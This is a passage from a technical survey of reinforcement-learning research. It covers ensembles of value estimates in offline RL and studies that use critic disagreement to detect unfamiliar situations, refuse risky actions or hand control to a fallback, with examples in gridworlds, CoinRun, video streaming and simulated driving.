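Ghasemipour and colleagues found the extra term necessary when the dynamics are chaotic, as with the hopper and walker, where small departures from the data can be harmful. They also found it necessary when the data are narrow, such as recordings of experts only. They suggest that an ensemble cannot accurately predict the values of poor actions if the data contain none. An alarm trained only on good behaviour could have the same weakness, since it would have no examples of what bad actions lead to.

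### Results on mazes and other tasks

MSG succeeds most clearly on D4RL's antmaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk from one corner of a maze to the opposite corner. In the data, the robot follows arbitrary paths and receives a reward only near the goal. The agent has to join pieces of different recordings into a route, so its Q-value estimates depend on long chains of Bellman targets.

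| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Small, diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

MSG with 64 critics averages 83.6 over the six datasets, compared with 63.0 for IQL, the best earlier method. The MSG scores use the best settings for each dataset, while the CQL and IQL scores come from those methods' own papers. Going from four critics to 64 helped most in the large mazes. MSG was also more sensitive to its settings with four critics.

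On the walking and running robots, MSG was competitive with CQL, and 64 critics did no better than four. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute this to the data, which resemble demonstrations for imitation. On nine control tasks from RL Unplugged, another offline benchmark, MSG with 64 critics scored slightly higher on average than MuZero Unplugged, a strong method that plans ahead. It matched or beat the best earlier results on every task except making a humanoid run, although its networks had about a sixtieth of the parameters.

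### Changing only the target

Ghasemipour and colleagues then changed two lines of MSG's code so that all the critics shared a target. Shared-LCB used the mean minus a multiple of the spread, and Shared-Min used the minimum. In the medium and large mazes, both failed completely with either 4 or 64 critics. On the walking and running robots, Shared-LCB with four critics did worse than a single critic. Shared-Min did better there, but its scores dropped sharply on 7 of 12 datasets when the ensemble grew to 64, while MSG's stayed the same.

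Because everything else stayed fixed, this is strong evidence that the choice of target caused the failures. It is weaker evidence that unwanted bonuses caused them, because the experiments compare returns and do not show whether the shared estimates were too high or too low. The drop with 64 critics looks more like excess pessimism, since a larger ensemble has a lower minimum. In a long maze with one reward at the end, accumulated penalties could also hide the reward.

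Separate targets were not enough by themselves. Training 64 separate networks ran at 0.11 times the speed of training one, so Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three cheaper ensembles, all with independent targets:

- A multi-head ensemble shares every layer except the last, and ran at 0.88 times the speed of one network.
- A MIMO (multi-input multi-output) ensemble feeds several copies of the input through one network and reads off several estimates, at 0.61 times the speed.
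- A batch ensemble shares its main weights and gives each member a small adjustment, at 0.29 times the speed.

Batch ensembles performed best of the three on the walking and running robots, but all three failed with most settings in the mazes. A likely reason is that critics with shared weights also share errors. Separate networks require more computation, which *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a drawback of plain ensembles.

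### The reply from SAC-N and EDAC

SAC-N and EDAC score very well on the walking and running robots even though both use a shared minimum. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) reports an even better average there with LB-SAC, a variant trained on larger batches. These results show that a shared target need not ruin a policy. An and colleagues also got good results on hopper with up to 500 critics, which conflicts with the drop that Ghasemipour and colleagues saw with 64. The conflict may not come from the targets, because the implementations differ in several ways, including MSG's CQL term and initial period of imitation.

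The objection is much weaker for the mazes. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023), Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues could not get SAC-N or EDAC to score above zero on antmaze, and they knew of no method with a better average there than MSG. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) uses a shared minimum for the walking and running robots but independent targets for antmaze. With ten critics, its method scored 61 and 65 on the large mazes.

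The pattern fits the argument about long chains, but antmaze also has rarer rewards and more varied data, so chain length may not fully explain it. A good score on the robot tasks also doesn't establish whether ensemble disagreement would identify risky actions.

### What the spread leaves out

The proof of Theorem 3.1 also shows that, with a shared target, the spread at a next action is √E[eᵢ²] after every round of training. This spread includes only the local error, however uncertain the later steps are. In the two-point example, the spread at point 1 is 1 with a shared target and 1.80 with independent targets. At a recorded action, the shared-target spread is zero, even if the target is badly wrong.

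This applies to any shared target, including REDQ's. Replacing the minimum with the mean corrected most of the error in the bus-control study, but it would not restore the missing part of the spread, because the critics would still share a target. The later version of that study, *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026), also used a compromise in which each critic's target weights its own estimate at 75% and the ensemble's minimum at 25%. Three-quarters of the disagreement about the next action then carries back to the current one.

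A shared-target ensemble can still detect an unfamiliar action. An and colleagues tested this by comparing recorded and random actions. Nikulin and colleagues repeated the test on walker data with 25 SAC-N critics, adding recorded actions altered by different amounts of noise, and the penalty again separated familiar from unfamiliar actions. An alarm built on such critics would probably sound when the agent proposed an unfamiliar action, but not one step earlier, when it took the familiar action that led there. That may be soon enough if the system can still safely refuse the unfamiliar action, but too late if a person needs several seconds to take over or a car can no longer stop.

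Independent targets give an earlier warning, but it is harder to interpret. In the line problem, the spread is wide everywhere to the left of the gap, although the data cover most of that region. An alarm would sound long before the agent reached the gap, and rejecting one action would not help if every alternative also led there. Such a large spread is a better reason to hand over control or change the plan than to reject a single action.

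Under both rules, the spread depends on how well the data cover what the policy will do, and with independent targets this includes coverage at future steps. The spread does not measure harm. The recorded rewards R appear in the unpenalized part of both formulas but not in the penalties, so at infinite width, changing the rewards from large gains to large losses would leave the spread the same for a given policy.

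### Estimating the same uncertainty with one network

Universal value-function uncertainties (UVU) estimates the spread of independently trained critics without training an ensemble. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, built it on random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network. The copy is accurate only on familiar inputs, so its error measures novelty. It measures the novelty of the current input only, so UVU changes what the copy learns.

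Let g be the fixed random network. UVU invents a reward for each recorded step,

r_g = g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′)

and trains a second network u on these rewards with ordinary Bellman targets. The invented rewards make g an exact solution, so u can recover g if the data cover everything the policy will do. The uncertainty is the squared difference (u − g)².

For example, suppose a policy takes two recorded actions and then an unrecorded one. Training never corrects u at the unrecorded action, where u happens to differ from g by 4. With γ = 0.7, the difference is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 one step earlier and 1.96 two steps earlier. Both recorded actions get a large uncertainty because the unrecorded action follows them, as they would with independent critics.

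Zanger and colleagues prove that at infinite width, half the expected squared difference equals the variance of an ensemble with independent targets. They also tested whether the estimate helps an agent refuse tasks. In a grid world with four coloured doors, the agent learned offline from a policy that was expert in most situations but always failed in some, such as when the door was on the north wall. Before starting, the agent had to reject a fixed number of door colours. It then received one of the remaining tasks. These are the average returns:

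| Basis for rejecting tasks | Smallest grids | Largest grids |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Spread of 3 critics | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Spread of 15 critics | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Spread of 35 critics | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

Rejecting tasks by the spread of 35 critics nearly doubled the return compared with rejecting at random, and UVU did about as well with much less computation. Random network distillation did worse than random rejection. Most combinations of task and grid appeared in the data, so novelty at the first step was a poor predictor of whether the agent would succeed. A modified version with added priors scored 10.41 and 5.64, which shows that performance depends heavily on how a method uses novelty.

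This is direct evidence that value disagreement can support refusal, but the conditions were favourable. The designers created the failures by leaving successful behaviour out of the data, which is the kind of gap that disagreement should detect. Because the agent always rejected the same number of tasks, it only had to rank them well, not set a threshold. Zanger and colleagues did not include an ensemble with a shared target, so the test does not measure how much independence contributed.

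### Two critics as a stand-in for separate training runs

Many agents have only two critics. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) asked whether disagreement between an agent's two critics resembles disagreement between agents trained from scratch in separate runs. They wanted separate runs to produce similar behaviour. Their method, QED, makes an agent's actions more random where its two critics disagree, which keeps different runs from settling early on different behaviours.

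They trained ten agents on each of 18 simulated control tasks. For each task, they compared the average difference between an agent's two critics during the first 15 rollouts with how much the average value estimates differed between the ten runs. The two were strongly related, with a straight line through the 18 tasks accounting for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). The difference between two critics trained together can therefore indicate which tasks will produce inconsistent estimates across runs, without training more agents.

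An alarm has to compare actions within a task, and a correlation across tasks does not show that disagreement can do this. Two critics could disagree more on average in a hard task and still agree about its most dangerous action. Part of the correlation may also come from scale, since tasks with larger values allow larger differences both within and between runs. Hussing and colleagues did not compare disagreement with true returns or harm, and ten separate runs can all produce the same error.

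QED also keeps a minimum level of randomness regardless of disagreement, because two untrained critics can both give values near zero when rewards are rare. Randomized priors address the same failure. A refusal rule based on two critics would need a similar safeguard, such as a separate check on how much relevant experience the agent has had.

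## Gridworlds, CoinRun and video streaming: early tests of value disagreement as an alarm

In 2019 and 2020, three research groups tested whether disagreement among value estimates could reveal when an agent was in a situation it couldn't handle reliably. One tried to predict when a game character would die, another tried to recognise unfamiliar situations, and the third handed control of a video player to a simpler program when the estimates disagreed. Some groups compared estimates of an action's value and others compared estimates of a state's value, a choice that limits what a system can do in response to an alarm.

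### The value of a state and the value of an action

A state-value function V(s) estimates the return from state s if the agent follows its policy. It is the average of the action values, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · Q(s, a)

Suppose a driving policy brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, and three critics judge two different states.

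| | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state, brake | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| First state, accelerate | −40 | 0 | 40 | 33 |
| **First state, state value** | 5 | 9 | 13 | 3.3 |
| Second state, brake | 5 | 9 | 13 | 3.3 |
| Second state, accelerate | 5 | 9 | 13 | 3.3 |
| **Second state, state value** | 5 | 9 | 13 | 3.3 |

The state values are identical in the two states, but the right responses differ. In the first state, the system should brake and refuse to accelerate, since the critics agree about braking. In the second, the critics disagree equally about both actions, so refusing one of them gains nothing and the system should hand over control. Disagreement about state values can show that a state is unfamiliar, but not which action to refuse. It also understates disagreement about unlikely actions. The spread of 33 for accelerating shrinks to 3.3 because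 the policy rarely accelerates.

Designers often use state values anyway because the training algorithm already estimates them. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, trains a state-value network to guide those adjustments but no action-value network.

### Lava in a gridworld

In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kenton, Filos and colleagues tested whether an agent that had met a danger in training would avoid it in a new layout. Each five-by-five grid has walls, one lava square and one goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +1, touching lava gives −1, and an episode that does neither within 50 steps gives 0. In the harder version, the agent sees only the three-by-three area around it and uncovers the rest of the map as it moves. Agents trained on between 1 and 1,000 grids, then had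 one attempt at each new grid. The researchers counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching lava as a catastrophe.

An ordinary DQN agent, which scores every move with one network and takes the best, still walked into lava on some new grids after near-optimal performance on 1,000 training grids. Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- **Averaging.** Nine DQNs with different random starting weights train separately, and the agent takes the move with the highest mean estimate.
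- **A blocker.** A separate classifier learns from recorded moves, each labelled by whether it ended in lava. If it gives the agent's chosen move more than a 50% chance of catastrophe, the system tries the next-best move. If no move passes, the episode ends.

Both remedies reduced catastrophes, as did combining them, but none eliminated them. The catastrophe rates in the main comparison were all between zero and roughly 10% of new grids. With more than 100 training grids, the blocker solved fewer new ones than the plain agent did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that it was over-cautious and stopped some episodes that would have ended well.

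Neither remedy uses the critics' spread. Averaging helps because one critic's mistake counts for only a ninth of the score. In an example from the paper, one of the nine DQNs would have moved left into the lava, but the average of all nine favoured a safe move. The blocker does refuse actions, but it learns directly from labelled catastrophes, which the agent must first experience in a simulator. It also recognises only the last step before the danger so, as Kenton and colleagues point out, it cannot help with an action that makes a catastrophe unavoidable many steps later.

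### Predicting a fall in CoinRun

Delayed danger is common in CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin through computer-generated levels. For an expanded version of the paper (July 2019), ensembles of five PPO agents trained on 10 to 200 CoinRun levels and then played 1,000 new ones. This time, combining the agents' choices did not significantly reduce catastrophes.

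OATML (2019), the Oxford research group that ran the study, suggests that the reason is timing. A jump takes about five steps to land, and the character cannot change course in mid-air. Each agent might have a sound plan for crossing a pit, one jumping early and another late, but a combination that switches between agents from one step to the next may carry out neither plan. In the gridworld every move takes effect at once, so the agents' plans do not depend on timing in this way.

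The ensemble was more useful as an alarm. At each step, the system computed

U = αμ + βσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' state values, and α and β are constants that the designer chooses. If U exceeded a threshold, the system predicted a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, from 1 to 10. With α = −1 and β = 1, for example, a state that all five agents value at 8 scores −8. If the mean stays at 8 but the spread rises to 4, the score rises to −4. A state that all five value at 2 scores −2, the strongest warning of the three, although nobody disagrees. The mean term therefore lets the alarm catch dangers that the agents recognise.

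The alarm's accuracy, which Kenton and colleagues measured with ROC curves and AUROC, depended on the number of training levels and on how far ahead it had to predict. With 10 training levels and a window of one step, using the ensemble's spread as well as its mean gave better predictions than the mean alone. Adding the spread helped less with a window of ten steps, and less again with 200 training levels. Catastrophes were also much easier to predict one step ahead than ten, whichever score the alarm used.

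The spread helped most one step before the catastrophe, which limits its use for handing over control. By then, a character about to land in lava has usually been in the air for several steps, and a person who took over could not save it. The alarm would have to sound before take-off, at least five steps ahead, when the spread added less. Kenton and colleagues scored the predictions but did not test an intervention. Their confidence intervals come from resampling one run through the test levels, so they do not show how much the result would change with five newly trained agents.

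The agents' value estimates can differ for reasons other than missing data, because each PPO agent learns the value of its own policy. If four agents can clear a certain pit and the fifth always falls in, the fifth agent's low value for that state is correct, and the spread reflects a difference in skill. When the system acts on a combination of the five policies, none of the five networks has learned the value of the combined policy. The spread may still predict trouble, since states that some agents cannot handle are probably harder.

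### Recognising unfamiliar situations

Sedlmeier, Gabor and their colleagues asked a narrower question: does disagreement separate situations like those in training from others? They used action values, taking the variance of the estimates for the action the agent had chosen. Their designs were:

- **Bootstrap:** ten output heads with shared layers and random masks, as in the Atari agent of Osband and colleagues.
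- **Bootstrap with prior:** the same heads with the randomized priors described earlier.
- **Dropout:** a single network that keeps using dropout after training. The system runs it many times on the same input and takes the variance of the answers. The main variant, concrete dropout, learns how often to switch parts off.

In a first study, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Sedlmeier and colleagues trained an agent to walk from the left half of a small grid to a target in the right half. They then swapped the two sides and compared the uncertainty on the original and mirrored grids over 10,000 training episodes. With the bootstrap, uncertainty on the original grid fell during training, and uncertainty on the mirrored grid stayed higher throughout. Adding the prior widened the gap. With dropout, uncertainty was at times higher on the mirrored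 grid, mostly early in training, but the order later reversed, so the same alarm rule could have worked after 1,000 episodes and failed after 5,000.

The follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), turned the variance into a yes-or-no classifier called UBOOD. The threshold is the average variance on training data plus one standard deviation, so it adjusts as the agent learns. If the variances followed a normal curve, UBOOD would flag about 16% of familiar steps, a high false-alarm rate for a system that calls a person each time.

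They tested it on a two-room grid and on a version of the lunar lander in which the landing pad moves. Each successive test setting moved the start and goal, or the pad, further from their training positions. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unfamiliar steps that raise an alarm).

| Estimator | F1 on the grid | F1 on the lander | Gap between familiar and unfamiliar during training |
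|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, with or without prior | 0.674 to 0.958 | Up to 0.903, with prior | Grew |
| Concrete dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 | Did not grow |

The bootstrap classifiers improved as the settings moved further from those used in training, while the dropout classifiers did not. On the lander, the version with the prior gave the best overall results. Using 80 dropout runs per input instead of 40 helped a little, but dropout still did worse. Sedlmeier and colleagues offer an explanation from work on image classification, where dropout networks had less capacity and less varied predictions than ensembles.

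The comparison between the estimators is convincing because the bootstrap did better in both environments throughout training. The scores are harder to interpret. If familiar and unfamiliar steps were equally common, an alarm that sounded at every step would have an F1 of 0.667, about the same as the bootstrap's lowest score. Episodes in which the agent gets lost may also run longer and contribute more unfamiliar steps, which would raise that alarm's score. Even the best score on the lander, 0.903, could come from an alarm that catches every unfamiliar step but also flags about a fifth of the familiar ones.

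Inaccurate labels may explain some of the low scores. In gridworld training, the agent started in columns 0 to 4 and had goals in columns 7 to 11. The first test setting shifted the starts one column right and the goals one column left. If positions are drawn evenly, 64% of its episodes have a start and goal that could also occur in training, yet every step is labeled unfamiliar. This overlap falls to 36%, 16%, 4% and zero in the next four settings, so scores may improve with distance partly because the labels become more accurate.

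A simpler alarm might have worked as well on the lander. The agent receives the pad's coordinates as input, and in the last setting the pad is always outside its training range, so checking the coordinates against that range would have flagged every episode. Sedlmeier and colleagues compared methods of estimating uncertainty with each other, but not with a direct check of the inputs.

With the bootstrap, settings that produced more uncertainty also produced lower returns in both environments. With dropout, uncertainty on the grid dropped sharply between the second and third test settings even though returns also fell. The bootstrap result compares averages over 30 runs in each setting, however, and moving the goal away from its training positions makes the task both less familiar and harder to complete. It does not show that, within one setting, the actions with the largest spread were the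 ones that went wrong. UBOOD computes its score for a particular action, but it was used only to label situations, not to reject actions.

### When a video player should stop trusting its agent

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handed control from a learned agent to a fallback policy and measured the results. The agent, Pensieve, chooses the quality at which a video player downloads each four-second piece of a film. Choosing too high a quality makes playback stall. The reward adds up the quality of the pieces and subtracts penalties for stalls and for changes in quality. The fallback is Buffer-Based, a simple rule that performs well on many kinds of network.

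Pensieve beat Buffer-Based when the network resembled its training data. On other networks it was usually worse, and sometimes worse than choosing video quality at random. Rotman and colleagues therefore compared three signals for deciding when to switch from Pensieve to Buffer-Based.

| Signal | What the system computes | When it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the state | A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data, checks the mean and variability of recent download speeds | The speeds fall outside the boundary three times in a row |
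| Disagreement among policies | Five separately trained agents each give probabilities for their next action; the score is the sum of their distances from the average | The score varies too much over the last five steps, several times in a row |
| Disagreement among value functions | Five networks estimate the value of the current state under one agent's policy; the score is again the sum of distances from the average | Same rule as for policies |

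For each of the two ensembles, the system discards the two members furthest from the average and scores the remaining three. It measures the distance between sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value functions differ only in their random starting weights. Unlike the CoinRun networks, they all estimate the value of the same policy, so differences in skill between agents cannot cause them to disagree.

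Two details of the ensemble rules could hide danger. If three value functions give 10 and two give −50, the average is −14. The two estimates of −50 are furthest from the average, so the system drops them and the remaining disagreement is zero. The system also compares the threshold with the variance of the disagreement over the last five steps, rather than with the disagreement itself. Five scores of 10 in a row have a variance of zero and would never trigger a switch, while scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.24. An agent that started out in an unfamiliar network, with large but steady disagreement, could therefore keep control.

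To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the ensemble thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well in the training conditions. They used six sets of network conditions, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four generated from probability distributions. When an agent met the conditions it had trained on, all three versions did better than Buffer-Based, but false alarms made them do worse than Pensieve alone.

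In the other 30 combinations, the agent was tested on conditions it had not trained on. There, a score of 0 matches the performance of random choice and 1 matches that of Buffer-Based.

- All three signals improved on unprotected Pensieve in the worst case, the mean and the median.
- Novelty of the state had the best mean and the best worst case.
- Disagreement among value functions had the highest single score, and its median was similar to that of novelty.
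- Disagreement among policies had a slightly better median than the other two, but its worst case was much lower and its mean was below 0, worse than random choice.

In slides for the conference version, *Online Safety Assurance for Learning-Augmented Systems* (2020), Rotman and colleagues conjecture why disagreement between values may work better as a signal than disagreement between policies. Several policies can be equally good, so well-trained agents may choose different actions in a familiar state, while their values would be similar. Policy disagreement is then high even in training conditions. Matching the other signals there requires a looser threshold, which misses real trouble elsewhere. They do not test this conjecture separately.

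Novelty detection switches to the fallback whenever the inputs look unfamiliar, even if Pensieve would perform well. Value disagreement can keep Pensieve running on an unfamiliar network if the value estimates agree, which sometimes earns more reward and sometimes goes badly. Novelty detection did better on average in these tests, probably because Pensieve usually did worse than the fallback on unfamiliar networks. Novelty detection also trained faster, taking under eight seconds, compared with about four hours for a value function and eight hours for an agent.

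Having Buffer-Based as a fallback made video streaming an easy setting for a handoff. Outside the training conditions, a player that always used Buffer-Based would score exactly 1, so an alarm is useful only if it keeps some of Pensieve's advantage in familiar conditions. A badly timed switch slightly reduces picture quality. State values also suited the decision, because the system had to choose which controller to use rather than which quality setting to refuse. The comparison covers only one threshold for each signal, and the signals might rank differently if a designer accepted more or fewer false alarms.

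### Later tests

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* conflicts most directly with Sedlmeier and colleagues' results. It added four kinds of uncertainty estimate to DQN agents and tested whether uncertainty rose in environments with completely random states, or with disturbed states, actions or dynamics. Dropout did poorly, as before, but so did ensembles. The two methods that passed were deep kernel learning, which feeds a network's features into a statistical model called a Gaussian process, and evidential networks, which output the parameters of their own uncertainty.

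Sedlmeier and colleagues used an ensemble whose heads each output a single number, while these networks also predict a variance and train on a different loss. The unfamiliar inputs also differed. A grid with its goal in the wrong half still resembles the training grids, while a random state may lie far outside the range of the training data, where a small ensemble is not guaranteed to disagree. The good F1 scores therefore may not carry over to stranger inputs, such as those from a broken sensor. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also reports that dropout sometimes gives better uncertainty estimates when it switches off individual connections rather than whole units.

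The type of change also matters for other detectors. In the lunar-lander benchmark described earlier, Mittag and colleagues found that several detectors easily recognised corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in how actions affect the lander remained difficult to detect. Moving the landing pad, as Sedlmeier and colleagues did, is closer to the easy cases because the change appears directly in the agent's input.

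*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also used CoinRun, to test an agent that could ask for help. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the PPO agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. In the test levels the coin was elsewhere, and the agent ran past it. When the agent asked for help, a second agent trained on such levels chose the next action.

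Trinh and colleagues had the agent ask for help based on five measures of how unsure it was about its action, such as the probability of its most likely move. All five worked better than never asking. But most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin, and asking at random moments at the same rate worked significantly better. An anomaly detector that used the agent's internal features did about as well as random asking.

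To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two idealised helpers on the test levels. The helper that saw the screen asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the agent's features probably do not represent the coin.

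They did not test a value ensemble, so their findings do not contradict the CoinRun result of Kenton and colleagues, but they do suggest a way such an ensemble could fail. If its heads share layers that discard information about the coin, none of their value estimates can depend on it. Separately trained agents might do no better, since all of them could earn full reward in training without detecting the coin, and would then all rate running past it as acceptable. Rotman and colleagues left out a useful check, the random baseline. Switching to the fallback at random moments would show how much of their improvement came from good timing and how much from using Pensieve less.

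*YRC-Bench* (2025) extends this kind of test to 19 environments, including 11 computer-generated games and 5 robot-manipulation tasks. In each environment, an agent learns when to yield control to an expert. The baselines include measures of action probability and the same type of anomaly detector that Trinh and colleagues used.

The variance of action values has also reappeared in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), which uses it to recognise environments unlike the randomly varied simulations in which an agent trained. The paper justifies the rule by splitting the critics' average squared error into two parts:

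average of (Qᵢ − Q*)² = σ² + (μ − Q*)²

Here Q* is the true value, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the critics' estimates. A large variance therefore guarantees a large average error, but the error can also be large when the variance is small, because an error that all the critics share appears only in the second term.

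## Simulated driving: refusing actions on which the critics disagree

*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) uses disagreement to refuse individual actions, whereas UBOOD only labels situations. The agent drives a simulated truck. If the critics disagree too much about its preferred action, it takes the best action on which they agree well enough. If there is no such action, it brakes hard.

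### The rule

The agent has ten Q-networks, each with a fixed random prior network as described earlier. Each network stores a given driving step with probability 0.5 and trains towards its own Bellman target. Because the targets are independent, as in MSG, the spread of the Q-values can include uncertainty about later steps. During training, one randomly chosen network drives for a whole episode.

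After training, the system chooses an action as follows:

1. For every action, it computes the mean of the ten estimates and their coefficient of variation, which is the spread divided by the mean.
2. It discards every action whose coefficient exceeds a threshold.
3. It takes the remaining action with the highest mean.
4. If no action remains, it takes a preset fallback action.

Suppose the threshold is 0.02 and the critics score four actions:

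| Action | Mean | Spread | Coefficient of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lane | 90 | 2.7 | 0.030 | Refused |
| Keep speed | 86 | 2.15 | 0.025 | Refused |
| Brake gently | 80 | 1.2 | 0.015 | Chosen |
| Brake hard | 70 | 0.7 | 0.010 | Allowed, but has a lower mean |

Unlike an alarm based on state values, this rule needs the fallback only when the critics disagree about everything the truck could do.

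### A truck on a one-way highway

The highway has three lanes in the same direction. The truck is 16 metres long, has a top speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h) and shares the road with 25 cars that aim for speeds between 15 and 35 m/s. Once a second, the agent chooses one of ten actions. Nine combine a lane choice (stay, move left or move right) with a small change of speed or none. The tenth, which is also the fallback, is to stay in lane and brake at 4 m/s². The truck earns up to 1 point per second for speed and loses 10 for a collision, for driving too close to another vehicle or for forcing another driver to brake sharply.

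After about four million training steps, the coefficient for the chosen action settled near 0.01 with little variation in ordinary traffic, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of up to 1 per step, values can approach 100, so this threshold allows a spread of at most about 2.

The trained agent then faced situations that never occurred in training. Whenever a vehicle came towards the truck, the coefficient rose above 0.2, ten times the threshold.

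In another scene, a vehicle has stopped 300 metres ahead in the truck's lane, and slower traffic blocks the lane beside it. An ordinary DQN agent braked too late and crashed. The ensemble's mean value was highest for keeping speed, which would also have ended in a crash. But the coefficient passed the threshold as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the truck's 200-metre sensor range, and the truck braked hard and stopped in time. Stopping from 25 m/s takes about 78 metres at 4 m/s², so the coefficient passed the threshold roughly five seconds before the last moment when hard braking could have prevented a crash. Braking at 1 m/s² would have taken 312 metres, which is more than the sensor range.

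The last scene tests whether the rule can refuse one action and allow another. A slow vehicle is ahead of the truck, and a car is approaching from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s. The DQN agent pulled out to overtake and caused a collision. The ensemble also gave changing lanes the highest mean value, but the coefficient for that action was above 0.025. The coefficient for staying in lane and braking gently was about 0.015, so the truck did that instead. Once the car had passed, the coefficient for changing lanes fell below the threshold and the truck overtook.

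In this scene, the critics' disagreement was not far above the threshold for the refused action and not far below it for the chosen one, whereas for an oncoming vehicle it was ten times the threshold. A somewhat looser threshold might have allowed the collision, and a threshold of 0.01 would also have rejected gentle braking.

Training the ensemble for five million steps took 72 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 36 hours for the single DQN. In ordinary traffic, the ensemble earned slightly more reward and its performance varied less. The refusal rule was switched off in those tests, so these gains came from training and averaging ten networks. For the same reason, the tests did not measure how often the rule would interrupt normal driving.

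### Crossing an intersection

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, applied the same rule to a car crossing a road with up to four other vehicles. Three-quarters of these vehicles drive straight through regardless of what the car does, and the rest stop. Four times a second, the agent chooses to go, give way or follow one of the other vehicles. It receives +1 for reaching the other side and −1 for a collision, with a small penalty for jerky driving. The fallback is to give way, braking harder than the agent normally can.

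In ordinary traffic, the coefficient of variation for the chosen action averaged about 0.04, and its 99th percentile was 0.15. The threshold for refusing an action was 0.2. A threshold at the 99th percentile would refuse about 1% of actions in ordinary traffic, which is too often when one crossing can involve up to 80 decisions.

| Conditions | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles at 8 to 12 m/s, as in training | Occasional collisions | None |
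| Other vehicles at fixed speeds of up to 20 m/s | More collisions at unfamiliar speeds | Most avoided, but some remain |

The test set had 100 episodes. If they were independent, finding no collisions would still be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. For the faster traffic, the paper gives the rates only as a graph, and it describes the collisions avoided as "most" in one place and "almost all" in another. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning When To Drive in Uncertain Scenarios* (2024), Tram writes more cautiously that the rule avoids "some collisions". The fallback took over in a larger share of episodes when the other vehicles were faster.

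Hoel and colleagues attribute the collisions in ordinary traffic to situations that rarely came up in training, where the random priors kept the estimates far apart. In one case, the agent did not brake early enough to avoid a crash. The coefficient rose well before the impact, while the agent was still making its mistakes, and with the rule switched on, the car braked in time.

The paper does not explain the collisions that remained in faster traffic. One possible cause is that the critics' disagreement rose too late for the car to brake. In a scene with a vehicle approaching at 20 m/s, the coefficient exceeded the threshold for every action just as the car had to brake, with no time to spare. The critics may also have agreed on a wrong estimate, which is most likely when a vehicle moves only a little faster than those in training.

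The paper also does not count timeouts, the episodes in which the car never gets across. A car that gives way for 20 seconds avoids a collision but fails at its task, so the drop in collisions does not show how many crossings the rule prevents.

### Separating randomness from lack of knowledge

Hoel, Wolff and Laine later measured this drawback in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021). They trained ten networks with random priors to predict the whole distribution of returns. For the preferred action, their method, EQN, computes both the spread of the networks' mean returns and the randomness of the environment, which it measures as Clements and colleagues did but expresses as a standard deviation. If either number exceeds its limit, a backup policy takes over.

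Unlike the earlier rule, this one applies the limit to the spread itself, without dividing by the mean. EQN also hands over control where the earlier rule would first look for another action on which the networks agree.

The task is to drive a truck across a busy road that obstacles partly hide from view. The agent receives a reward of +10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or a near miss. The other cars ignore the truck, so collisions are more common than they would be with attentive drivers. The results below are averages over five trained agents, each tested on 1,000 episodes in conditions like those of training.

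| Agent | Limit on randomness | Limit on spread | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | None | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ordinary critics with priors | None | None | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| EQN | None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
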